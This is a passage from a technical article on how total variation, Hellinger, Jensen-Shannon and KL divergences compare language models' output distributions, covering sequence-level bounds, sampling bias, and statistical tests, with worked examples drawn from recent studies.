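TV sums the differences across all tokens, so many small changes to unlikely tokens can add up to a noticeable total. According to *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026), a typical next-token distribution has a few dominant tokens and a long tail of unlikely ones, and the vocabulary of Meta's Llama models grew from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3.

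For example, suppose that a model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 100,000 tail tokens, so that each has a probability of 0.000001. After an update, the main token has 0.88, a token that had no probability before has 0.02, and each tail token is 10% more or less likely, with half going each way. The contributions are:

| Part of the vocabulary | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
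|---|---|---|---|
| Main token and new token | 0.020 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 tail tokens | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Tail's share of the total | 20% | 1% | 2% |

The number of tail tokens doesn't matter in itself. If 1,000 tokens had shared the same 0.10 of probability and changed by the same 10%, the figures would be identical. The tail contributes almost nothing to H² and JS because its relative changes are small. A tail token that became ten times as likely would count for much more in those two measures.

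Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, report how concentrated JS can be in practice. They studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. For each condition, they wrote 50 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five films, but only one contained hints. They computed JS between the model's next-token distributions after the two conversations. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens.

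In the inspected samples, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the total JS. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of film titles associated with the hinted identity, not common function words. This suggests that a short token list can capture most of a large JS. But the inspected samples all had a high divergence, so some tokens had changed a great deal in each. The top tokens' share may be lower when a change is small and spread over many tokens, and it may be lower for TV, as in the example above.

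Spreading a change evenly also raises TV relative to the squared measures. TV averages |u|, while KL, H² and JS average u², so for a fixed average of u², TV is largest when every answer changes by the same proportion. Felicio added equal random noise to the logits of the top 64 tokens and compared the result with real compression methods. At the same mean KL, the noise gave a median of 11% more TV and 14% more changed hard predictions. Real compression therefore probably changes predictions less evenly, either across tokens or across positions in the text.

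### Do the rankings agree in practice?

Several studies have computed more than one measure on the same data, and their main conclusions rarely depend on the choice. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that language models and people gave to speeches. Lower values mean a closer match with the human labels:

| Compared with human labels | TV, detailed labels | JS, detailed labels | TV, broad labels | JS, broad labels |
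|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human labels | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Four models combined | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Random baseline | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With broad labels, TV and JS put all seven rows in the same order. With detailed labels, there are a few ties, but no pair of rows swaps places. The inequalities also help identify the unit of JS. JS in nats can't exceed 0.693 × TV, which would be 0.52 for the random baseline, so the reported 0.69 must be in bits or be the square root of JS.

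This agreement is partly due to the large differences between the models. At a TV of 0.5, JS can vary by a much smaller factor than at a TV of 0.01. Studies of models that differ this much therefore provide little evidence about whether TV and JS would agree on which of two minor updates changed a model more.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models predict the distribution of people's answers, chose TV as its main measure because, unlike KL, it is symmetric and bounded. JS is too. The paper computed TV and JS for a subset of models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.92, which it takes as evidence that the two rank models consistently. But Pearson correlation compares the scores' values, not their order, so models with similar scores could still rank differently under the two measures.

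*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave people and models puzzles with several valid solutions and compared how often each solution came up, using TV, the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Hellinger distance. Every pair of models was closer together than any model was to people on all three. Other measures in the paper showed the same pattern. For example, two models' most common solutions matched on 54 to 68% of puzzles, while a model's matched people's on 43%.

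Yan and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure affected which layers of a model seemed to cause the change in recommendations. They reran the conversation without hints, but replaced one layer's activations at the last token with those from the conversation with hints. The layer's score was

1 − JS(patched, hinted)/(JS(unhinted, hinted) + 0.005)

limited to the range 0 to 1. Replacing JS with TV or with a symmetric version of KL kept 7 to 9 of the 10 highest-scoring layers.

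The JS and TV scores would mean different things, though. If a patch closes half of a small gap, the remaining JS is a quarter of the original, so the layer scores about 0.75, while TV would give about 0.5. The constant 0.005 also has a much larger effect on JS. For the pair (0.50, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.40), JS is 0.0051 nats, so a patch that does nothing would score 0.50, compared with 0.05 if the same formula used TV. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out the 40% of samples with the lowest JS before averaging.

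TV is also easier to compare with a change in percentage points. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured how language models' answers to four-option questions change when they answer in a group instead of alone. It reports TV and JS (in bits) alongside the conformity shift, which is the change in how often a model picks the option it favoured less when alone. If all the movement is towards or away from that option, TV equals the size of the shift. The paper lists the cases where TV and the size of the shift differ by more than 0.02, which shows where the group also changed how the model divided its answers among the other options. JS can't be used for this check, because its value for a shift of ten percentage points depends on where the shift starts.

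The choice of divergence matters more when a formula uses its value directly. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) multiplies an uncertainty score by a penalty that grows with the divergence between two distributions. With the Hellinger distance H scaled from 0 to 1, the penalty is 1/(1 − H²). For the two changes at the start, this gives 1.005 for the shift towards "yes" and 1.026 for the shift towards refusing. Replacing H² with TV gives 1.11 and 1.05, which reverses the order. The paper describes the choice as depending on "which kind of calibration error is most important to detect".

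## What changes when the prediction is a sequence of tokens?

A language model's reply is usually hundreds of tokens long, and the model draws each token from a new predictive distribution that depends on the text so far. We can therefore measure the distance between two models in two ways. The *per-token* distance compares their next-token distributions after the same text, and the *whole-output* distance compares the probabilities they give to complete replies.

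Model 1 gives a reply x of n tokens the probability

P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and model 2's probability, Q(x), is the same product with q in place of p. TV, H² and JS apply to P and Q as before, with a whole reply as the "answer". In the guessing game, the player now reads the full reply before naming the model.

The mean per-token TV and the whole-output TV can be very different. Suppose two models write 100-token replies that begin with "Yes" or "No". Model 1 begins with "Yes" 90% of the time and model 2 10% of the time, but after the same first token their continuations have the same distribution. The per-token TV is 0.8 on the first token and 0 on the other 99, so its mean is 0.008, while the whole-output TV is 0.8.

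There are too many possible replies to compute a whole-output distance by listing them. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁹⁰ replies of 500 tokens. Even if the models choose only among their 20 most likely tokens at each step, about 10⁶⁵⁰ remain.

### KL adds up exactly

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the whole-output KL is a sum over positions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E₁[KL(pₜ‖qₜ)]

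Here pₜ and qₜ are the two models' next-token distributions at position t, and E₁ is the average over text that model 1 generates. An engineer can estimate KL(P‖Q) by sampling replies from model 1, computing both models' next-token distributions at every position, summing the KL values along each reply and averaging the sums over replies. The replies must come from model 1 because KL(P‖Q) is an average over P.

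Engineers still mostly use KL to compare language models, in large part because of this chain rule, according to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026). TV has no such formula, and neither H² nor JS is a plain sum of its per-token values, though they do have bounds.

### Bounds for TV and Hellinger

For TV, let the two models write their replies side by side, using the best coupling at each token. As long as the replies match, the chance that they split at position t is the TV between pₜ and qₜ. The text they share up to that point is no more likely than it would be if model 1 wrote alone, so

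TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E₁[TV(pₜ, qₜ)]

The same argument works with text from model 2.

The triangle inequality gives a similar bound for H. Consider a series of hybrids, where hybrid t takes its first t tokens from model 1 and the rest from model 2. Hybrid 0 is model 2 and hybrid n is model 1. Hybrids t − 1 and t differ only in which model writes token t, and the H² between them is E₁[H²(pₜ, qₜ)]. Adding up the steps gives

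H(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ √E₁[H²(pₜ, qₜ)]

This bound is weak for long replies. If the expected H² is h at every position, the bound on the whole-output H² is n²h, whereas the product rule for independent tokens gives at most nh.

T. S. Jayram proved in 2009 that dependence between the tokens costs only a constant factor. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) states the result with a constant of 7:

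H²(P, Q) ≤ 7 Σₜ E₁[H²(pₜ, qₜ)]

Jayram was working on communication complexity, the study of how many bits parties must exchange to compute something together. Machine learning researchers later took up the theorem. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derived a weaker bound from the triangle inequality, and *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) improved it using Jayram's method. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) calls the theorem "surprisingly non-obvious".

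The proof uses hybrids, which take their predictions from one model at any chosen set of positions and from the other model at the rest. The overlap of two hybrids is the sum of √(first hybrid's probability × second hybrid's probability) over all replies. If the two hybrids use opposite models at every position, that product contains each p and each q exactly once, so every such pair has the same H² as the two original models. This lets the proof break a switch at every position into switches at smaller and smaller sets of positions, losing only a constant factor in total.

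*Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems* (2026) notes that the constant is 1 when the tokens are independent. A constant of 1 isn't enough for dependent tokens. Suppose model 1 begins a reply with "Sorry" 1% of the time and model 2 does so 4% of the time. After "Sorry" they never choose the same second token, and after any other opening their predictions are identical. H² is 0.0051 for the first token and 0.0251 for the whole output. On text from model 1, the expected per-token values add up to only 0.0051 + 0.01 = 0.0151, because model 1 rarely writes the opening that leads to the disagreement.

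The overlap formula shows where the gap comes from. Each extra token reduces the overlap by the next-token H², weighted by the square root of the two models' probabilities for the text so far:

H²(P, Q) = Σₜ Σ √(P(text)Q(text)) × H²(pₜ, qₜ)

The inner sum runs over every possible text before position t. The chain rule is exact, but its weights are not the probabilities of either model. Since √(PQ) is never more than (P + Q)/2, the whole-output H² is at most the sum of the expected per-token values when half of the texts come from each model. In the "Sorry" example, that sum is 0.0301. An engineer who can generate text with both models can therefore replace the 7 with 1.

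This also bounds JS. In bits, JS lies between H² and 1.443 H², so the JS of the whole output is at most 1.443 times the sum of the expected per-token JS, where the expectation is again over text drawn half from each model.

The H² between whole outputs also bounds the expected H² at each position. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that the expected H² of one part of an outcome, given the rest, is at most four times the H² of the whole. If the whole-output H² is 0.01, the expected H² at every position is at most 0.04 on text from either model.

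For sequences in which each item depends on only a few others, *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (2016) bounds the H² of the whole sequence by the sum of the H² of small groups, with no constant factor. Each group consists of an item and the items it depends on. This doesn't help with language models, because the last token can depend on all the earlier ones, so its group is the whole reply.

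### Five hundred tokens

Suppose two models each write 500 independent tokens, with next-token distributions of (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49). At each token, the two distributions have a TV of 0.01 and an H² of 0.00005.

| Method | Value for 500 tokens | Resulting limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-token TV | 5 | none |
| Triangle inequality for H | H ≤ 3.5 | none |
| Jayram's bound with constant 7 | H² ≤ 0.175 | 0.57 |
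| Product rule for H² | H² ≈ 0.025 | 0.22 |
| Chain rule for KL | 0.100 nats | 0.22 |

The first two limits are useless because TV and H never exceed 1. For the whole sequence, H² = 1 − 0.99995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025, so TV ≤ √(H²(2 − H²)) ≈ 0.22. The true TV is about 0.18, so the best player names the right model 59% of the time.

The sum of 5 is the average number of places where the two replies differ if the models write side by side with the best coupling at each token. But a player sees only one reply, in which the first token appears 250 times on average under one model and 255 under the other. That count has a standard deviation of about 11, so random variation mostly hides the difference.

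The sum of the per-token TVs can also be the tighter bound. Suppose model 1 never writes a certain token and model 2 writes it 1% of the time at each of ten positions. The per-token TV is again 0.01 and the sum is 0.10, close to the true whole-output TV of 0.096, while the Hellinger bound is 0.31. The first pair of models has the same sum over ten tokens, but its true TV is only 0.025. It's worth computing both bounds and keeping the smaller.

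KL did as well as Hellinger in the table only because both models gave both tokens nonzero probability. If, at one of the 500 positions, model 1 gave probability 0.001 to a token that model 2 gave probability 0, KL would be infinite, while the sum of H² values would rise by only about 0.0005.

### Text that neither model wrote

All these bounds require text generated by the models. It is often more convenient to run both models over a fixed text, such as a news article or a reference answer, and average the per-token distances. That average measures how similarly the models continue that text, but it does not bound the whole-output distance.

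For example, suppose two models each begin a reply with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. They continue identically after "Yes" but never choose the same next token after "No". If the reference answer begins with "Yes", every per-token distance along it is zero, although the whole-output TV is 0.5. On text sampled from either model, the expected TV at the second token is 0.5, so the sum bound would have shown the difference.

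Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studies how much one model's answers change when the same question is worded differently, and warns that JS between two wordings can be low even when the generated answers differ. One diagnostic in the thesis feeds the model the reference answer token by token after each wording, averages the next-token distributions over the answer, and computes JS between the two averages. At every step the model sees the correct preceding text, so an early difference can't grow as it would when the model reads its own output. Averaging over the tokens first lowers JS further, as pooling always does.

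Sadrieh therefore also computed JS on the first token after the prompt, which doesn't use the reference answer. The two versions didn't differ significantly, which Sadrieh attributes to the short answers in the data, so the thesis doesn't demonstrate the problem Sadrieh warns about. It does provide some evidence that a low JS is an unreliable sign of consistent answers. Sadrieh compared training methods across four models and measured how much the score of a generated answer varied with the prompt's wording. On familiar tasks, methods with a lower JS also had less variation, with mean rank correlations of 0.66 for the reference-answer version and 0.71 for the first-token version. On new tasks, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.13.

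### Estimating the whole-output distance directly

If both models report their probabilities, we can estimate the whole-output distance without any per-token bound. The guessing game supplies the method. Flip a fair coin to pick a model, let it write a reply, and add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the reply's tokens. If d is model 1's total minus model 2's, in nats, then the probability that model 1 wrote the reply is

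r = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Putting r into the three scores from the guessing game and averaging over many replies gives unbiased estimates of TV, H² and JS.

| d | r | TV score | H² score | JS score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.113 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.837 | 0.942 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A total of 5 nats over 500 tokens is only 0.01 nats per token, yet it almost settles which model wrote the reply.

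Each reply's score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with the number of replies as n. To estimate the divergence to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 replies are enough, however long they are. If the prompt for each reply is picked at random from the probe set, the average score estimates the mean divergence over that set.

Replies from one model are enough to estimate TV. Price and colleagues average max(0, 1 − Q/P) over replies from model 1, which also stays between 0 and 1. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer requests for next-token probabilities. The corresponding formula for H² averages 1 − √(Q/P), which can be very negative on a single reply, so the coin flip is safer for H².

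Price and colleagues used the coin-flip formula to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Both ran Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights, so any difference came from the software. Each generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens to the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint", sampling from the 20 most likely tokens. The whole-output TV was 0.586, so the best possible player, shown one story, could correctly identify the program that generated it 79% of the time.

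About half of that, 0.29, came from stories containing a token that one program had left out of its top 20. Such a story has a probability of zero under that program, so its TV score is 1 and an estimate of KL would be infinite. In the other stories, the programs' log-probabilities for a token differed with a standard deviation of 0.051. If these differences were independent, they would add up to a standard deviation of about 1.14 over 500 tokens. Polyanskiy and Wu's formula for the TV between two normal distributions then gives about 0.43. The measured average for those stories was about 0.42, so small differences at each token seem enough to explain it.

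The result depended heavily on the settings. TV was 0.86 with the top 5 tokens and 0.45 with the top 100. A coding prompt gave 0.37, probably because the model was more certain of each token. Whole-output TV also can't fall as replies get longer, because truncation is a channel, and applying the same channel to both distributions can't increase TV. Price and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the length, the truncation and the serving configuration with every such distance.

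The programs' built-in functions for scoring a finished text can give different log-probabilities from generation because they follow different steps. SGLang's function gave a probability of zero to 37% of the stories SGLang had just written. Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the story again, forced it to pick the recorded tokens, and saved the probabilities it computed along the way.

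Even then, the same program can return slightly different probabilities each time, depending on which other requests it is processing. This noise inflates the estimated TV, so a program can appear to differ from itself. Averaging the probabilities over repeated runs before computing r reduces the error. In one test, two settings that ran the same underlying code at first had as large an estimated TV as two that ran different code. With more repeats, the first pair's estimate kept falling towards the value for a program compared with itself, while the second pair's settled at a positive value.

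## What if only sampled answers or single labels are available?

Many commercial models return text but no probabilities. An engineer can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If 47 of 100 replies are "yes", the estimated probability of "yes" is 0.47. But putting such estimates into the formulas for TV, H² and JS gives values that are too high on average, because two samples usually differ even when they come from the same model.

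Suppose two identical models each answer 100 times, choosing uniformly at random among ten answers. The true TV and JS are 0, but the estimates computed from the counts average about 0.17 for TV and 0.03 bits for JS.

### Why counts exaggerate the difference

The shares of each answer in the two samples, p̂ and q̂, average out to p and q over many repetitions. TV, H² and JS are jointly convex, which is also why pooling hides differences, so the divergence between two averages is never larger than the average divergence. The measured TV, H² or JS is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true value.

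To find the size of the error in TV, take one answer to which both models give probability p. Each share has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the difference p̂ − q̂ has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. This difference is roughly normal, and the average size of a normal variable centred on 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Halving that and adding up over the answers gives

average TV ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p)/(πn))

For k equally likely answers, two samples of n answers from the same model have an average TV of about √((k − 1)/(πn)), which is 0.169 for k = 10 and n = 100. The average is lower when one answer is much more likely than the others. If one answer has a probability of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, two samples of 100 have an average TV of about 0.06. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves that Σ|p̂ − p|, where p̂ is the sampled frequency of an answer and p its true probability,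 averages at most √(k/n) for any distribution over k answers. By the triangle inequality, the TV between two samples from one model also averages at most √(k/n), which is 0.32 for k = 10 and n = 100.

For JS, the error comes from entropy. A sample looks more concentrated than its source, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the classical result that entropy computed from n answers is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. JS is the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions. The midpoint rests on 2n answers, so its entropy is too low by only (k − 1)/(4n). The average of the other two entropies is too low by (k − 1)/(2n), which leaves

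average JS ≈ (k − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(4n) = (k − 1)/(4n) nats

In the example, this is 9/400 = 0.0225 nats, or 0.032 bits. H² has the same error, 0.0225, because it nearly equals JS in nats when the differences are small.

| Answers per model | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 0.085 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 |
| 1,600 | 0.042 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 |

Four times as many answers halve the error in TV and quarter the error in the other two.

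These formulas assume that each answer appears several times in the samples. If two identical models choose evenly among 1,000 answers and each replies 100 times, the samples barely overlap, and the measured TV is about 0.91 instead of 0.

When the models really do differ, the average error shrinks for TV but not for JS. For p = (0.50, 0.50) and q = (0.60, 0.40), with 100 answers from each model, the measured TV averages 0.105 against a true 0.10. The measured difference rarely has the wrong sign, so random errors that raise it mostly cancel those that lower it. The measured JS averages 0.011 bits against a true 0.0073, which is 50% too high.

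### Comparing a model with itself

One remedy is to measure the apparent distance between a model and itself. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, did this for 165 language models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to other companies' servers. Customers there can't easily check that the advertised model is the one answering. Bruckner gave each model ten trivial tasks, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each model answered all 40 questions 30 times, or 15 times if it was expensive. This took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

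The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner computed JS in bits for each question and averaged the results. KL would have been infinite for most pairs, because a sample of 30 answers from one model nearly always lacks some answer that the other model gave.

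For the baseline, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared them. The median JS on a single question was 0.075 bits between halves from the same model and 0.489 bits between halves from different models. Sampling alone can produce a value like 0.075, since two samples of 15 answers drawn evenly from four options have an average JS of about 3/60 nats, or 0.072 bits.

Averaged over all 40 questions, the distance between two halves separated genuine claims of identity from false ones, with 7.3% of genuine claims rejected and 7.3% of false ones accepted. This error rate rose to 10.6% with eight questions and 23.3% with one. Bruckner also guessed each model's family, such as GPT or Mistral, from its nearest neighbour, and was right for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance. Heavy retraining can hide a model's origins, though. A model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was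 closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

The baseline distance between samples from one model should be measured with the same sample size as the distance between two models. Bruckner calls Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, indistinguishable from an open Qwen model, because the distance between them, 0.141, matches the median distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. But each half holds 15 answers per question, while Bruckner defines the distance between two models using all of their answers, normally 30 per question. With 30 answers, the distance between two samples from one model should be nearer 0.07. The two models are still far closer than a typical pair, whose distance is 0.463, but the comparison doesn't show that they are the same.

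Bruckner also compared the same model at different providers. The median distance was 0.227, and 10 of 34 pairs exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. The paper says that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, but this overstates the result, because about 95% of pairs of different models also exceed that percentile.

For JS, subtracting the same-model baseline removes most of the error. In the two-answer example, the baseline is 0.0036 bits and the measured average is 0.0109, so the difference, 0.0073, matches the true value. The same subtraction fails for TV, where the baseline is 0.056 and the measured average is 0.105, which leaves 0.049, about half the true value. Reporting the measured TV next to its baseline is better.

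### Shuffling the answers

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose one model answers "yes" 50 times out of 100 and another 60 times, which gives a TV of 0.10. The test pools all 200 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 100, and computes the TV between the groups each time. About 20% of the splits give a TV of 0.10 or more, so the samples are weak evidence that the models differ.

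With large samples, a formula can replace shuffling. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022), which compares time series by their patterns of rises and falls, notes that JS follows a chi-square distribution when both samples come from one source. In the normalisation used here, with n samples from each model and k possible answers, 4n times JS in nats has k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten answers and 100 samples each, about 5% of comparisons between identical models therefore give a JS above 0.061 bits. Shuffling is safer when many answers are rare, because it doesn't rely on large counts.

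Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used this kind of test with both TV and JS. They studied six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that return answers but not their probabilities. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then answered, 100 times alone, four-option questions with two candidate words and two fillers each. Finally, it answered them again after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the candidate it favoured less when alone.

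If the model had written both words earlier, the rate at which it chose the group's word rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, the rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and 0 for a word with a very different meaning.

The models picked a filler in only 583 of 197,976 answers, so nearly all of the shift was between the two candidates. TV was within 0.02 of the size of the shift in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons. JS varied with the starting point, as expected. GPT-6 Sol went from never choosing "collected" to choosing it 10% of the time, which gave a JS of 0.05 bits. GPT-6 Luna went from choosing "corroded" 33% of the time to 43%, which gave a JS of 0.01 bits. TV was about 0.10 in both cases, but only the first change was statistically significant.

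Each permutation test shuffled the labels "alone" and "group" 20,000 times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons, so up to about 79 of the 1,584 could be false alarms at the 5% level. They did correct the separate tests of the shift itself.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a measured distance would vary if someone repeated the experiment. It draws n of the collected answers at random with replacement and recomputes the distance. Repeating this 1,000 times and keeping the middle 95% of the values gives an interval.

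Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, used bootstrapping to study how sample size affects TV when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is asked to choose the best music album ever. The model's 300 answers to the plain question named only two albums. Another 300 answers, collected after telling the model that the user disliked its favourite, named eleven. From each set they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples at each of several sizes and measured the TV between each sample and the full set. Both the distance and its interval shrank as the samples grew, and the set with eleven albums needed larger samples. They conclude that no single sample size suits every task.

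The paper's own main comparisons used 50 answers per condition, and some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. At one temperature setting, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 44 times out of 50 by default and 48 times when told that the user was a woman. The paper classes this as a reinforced preference, but in a permutation test, a difference that large occurs by chance 27% of the time.

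A bootstrap interval can't show that two models are identical, because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the counts. For the two identical models with ten answers, the measured TV averages 0.17 and the resampled values average about 0.24, so the interval is well above the true value of 0. A permutation test is the right way to check whether the models differ at all, and a bootstrap interval is suited to judging the size of a clear difference.

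The bootstrap can also estimate the error and subtract it. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) notes that this is possible for JS because JS is always finite. The correction works less well for TV. In the same example, the estimated error is 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07, and subtracting it from 0.17 leaves 0.10 instead of 0. For JS, the estimated error nearly equals the measured value, so the corrected result is close to 0.

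### Fewer answers, or more samples

Merging answers that mean the same thing lowers k, and so the error. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's conditions, all 50 replies had different wording but named only five albums. Two such samples of raw text from the same prompt could easily have a TV of 1. Grouping by album is a channel, so it can't increase the true divergence between two models.

The grouping rule still affects the result. In another of their experiments, the model classified a borrower's risk and then explained its answer. In some replies, it first wrote "High risk", then worked through the rules and corrected its answer to "Medium risk". A grouping rule based on the first line counts these replies as wrong, but one based on the whole reply counts them as right.

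Adding questions doesn't reduce the error, because every question has it. With ten equally likely answers and ten samples per question, two identical models have a mean TV of about 0.50, whether there are 100 questions or 100,000. Hoeffding's margin covers only the random choice of questions. For the same total number of samples, taking 100 samples on a tenth as many questions would bring the mean down to 0.17. Bringing it to 0.01 would take about 28,600 samples per question.

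Fewer samples are enough if the engineer knows both distributions and only wants to know which one produced the answers. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove that the best test has an error rate of at most ε after ln(1/ε)/(JS × ln 2) answers, with JS in bits. For the pair (0.50, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.40) and an error rate of 1%, this gives about 910 answers, the same as the Hellinger rule.

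They also consider a tester who guesses the model after each answer and then takes a majority vote. Their bound for this method is 2 ln(1/ε)/JS², but the proof assumes that a single guess is equally likely to be wrong whichever model is answering. This assumption fails for the same pair. The best single guess is model 2 after "yes" and model 1 after "no". Model 1 answers "yes" half the time, so when it is the source, the vote is right only about half the time, however many answers the tester collects.

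Majority voting can require many more answers than necessary even where the assumption holds. Suppose the models predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). A tester who waits for one of the two rare answers needs 38 answers to identify the model correctly 99% of the time, while one who flips a coin after each common answer and then takes a majority vote needs about 540.

### People as the reference

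The reference distribution can also come from a group of people. On many tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive, careful readers disagree, and it may be reasonable to expect a model to match their split. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) propose the *Human Distribution Calibration Error* (DistCE) in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. DistCE for one input is the TV between the model's predictive distribution and the shares of people who chose each label.

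They designed it to replace expected calibration error (ECE), which gives misleading results when people disagree. ECE groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the accuracy, usually judged against the majority label. A classifier that predicted exactly how people split would always favour the majority label, so its accuracy would be 100%. Its confidence would be lower because people disagree, and ECE would count the gap as an error.

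Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier that copied the human shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a trained language model. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but its mean DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment reduced the number of both very poor and nearly perfect predictions.

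To estimate the lowest DistCE a model could realistically reach, they drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treated the shares as a prediction. Because of sampling error alone, the mean TV between such a prediction and the full set of votes is at most about 0.11, even if people split evenly three ways. Some of RoBERTa's errors were much higher.

Few datasets have 100 labels per input. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) measured DistCE for GPT-3.5 on three sets of texts that people had judged for abuse or offensiveness. At a medium temperature, shares computed from ten sampled answers had a mean DistCE of 0.07 to 0.25. Asking the model to state the split of opinion directly gave 0.20 to 0.36. In one dataset, most texts had two or three annotators. With two annotators, the human shares can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a model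 that correctly predicts a share of 0.8 has a DistCE of at least 0.2 on every text.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its detailed labels sort passages into ten categories of solidarity or anti-solidarity with migrants. On these labels, the annotators differed from each other by a mean TV of 0.45 and from the combined vote of three open models by 0.49.

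The real gap between the models and the annotators is probably larger than 0.04. Each passage had only three to five human votes, so sampling noise could account for most of the measured distances. This noise probably inflates the human baseline the most, because the researchers split those votes into two even smaller groups to calculate it. If everyone is equally likely to choose either of two labels, for example, two groups of two voters have an average TV of 0.375, even though the voters in both have the same preferences. Two groups of three have an average of 0.31.

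Group size also helps explain why the three models together beat each one alone. A single model puts all its probability on one label. In the example with two equally likely labels, this gives an average TV of 0.5 from any group of voters, compared with 0.31 for three votes. Some of the ensemble's advantage would therefore exist even if all three models imitated the annotators equally well.

### One label per input

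Most datasets have a single label for each input. Overconfidence is rewarded if we treat the label as a distribution with probability 1 on one answer and average TV, H² or JS between it and the model's prediction.

Suppose that 70% of people would label an input "yes" and 30% "no", so that p = (0.7, 0.3), and that the dataset contains one person's label. If the label is y and the model gives it probability q(y), TV is 1 − q(y). Averaged over labels drawn from p, this is

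1 − Σ pq

which is lowest when q puts everything on the likeliest answer. The correct prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has an average TV of 0.42, while (1, 0) has 0.30.

For a single label y, the squared Hellinger distance H² is 1 − √q(y), and its average over labels drawn from p is 1 − Σ p√q. With the q's summing to 1, this average is smallest when the derivative p/(2√q) is the same for every answer. Then √q is proportional to p, so q is proportional to p². Here p² is (0.49, 0.09), which rescales to (0.84, 0.16).

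For JS, write q for the model's "yes" probability. The average is lowest when

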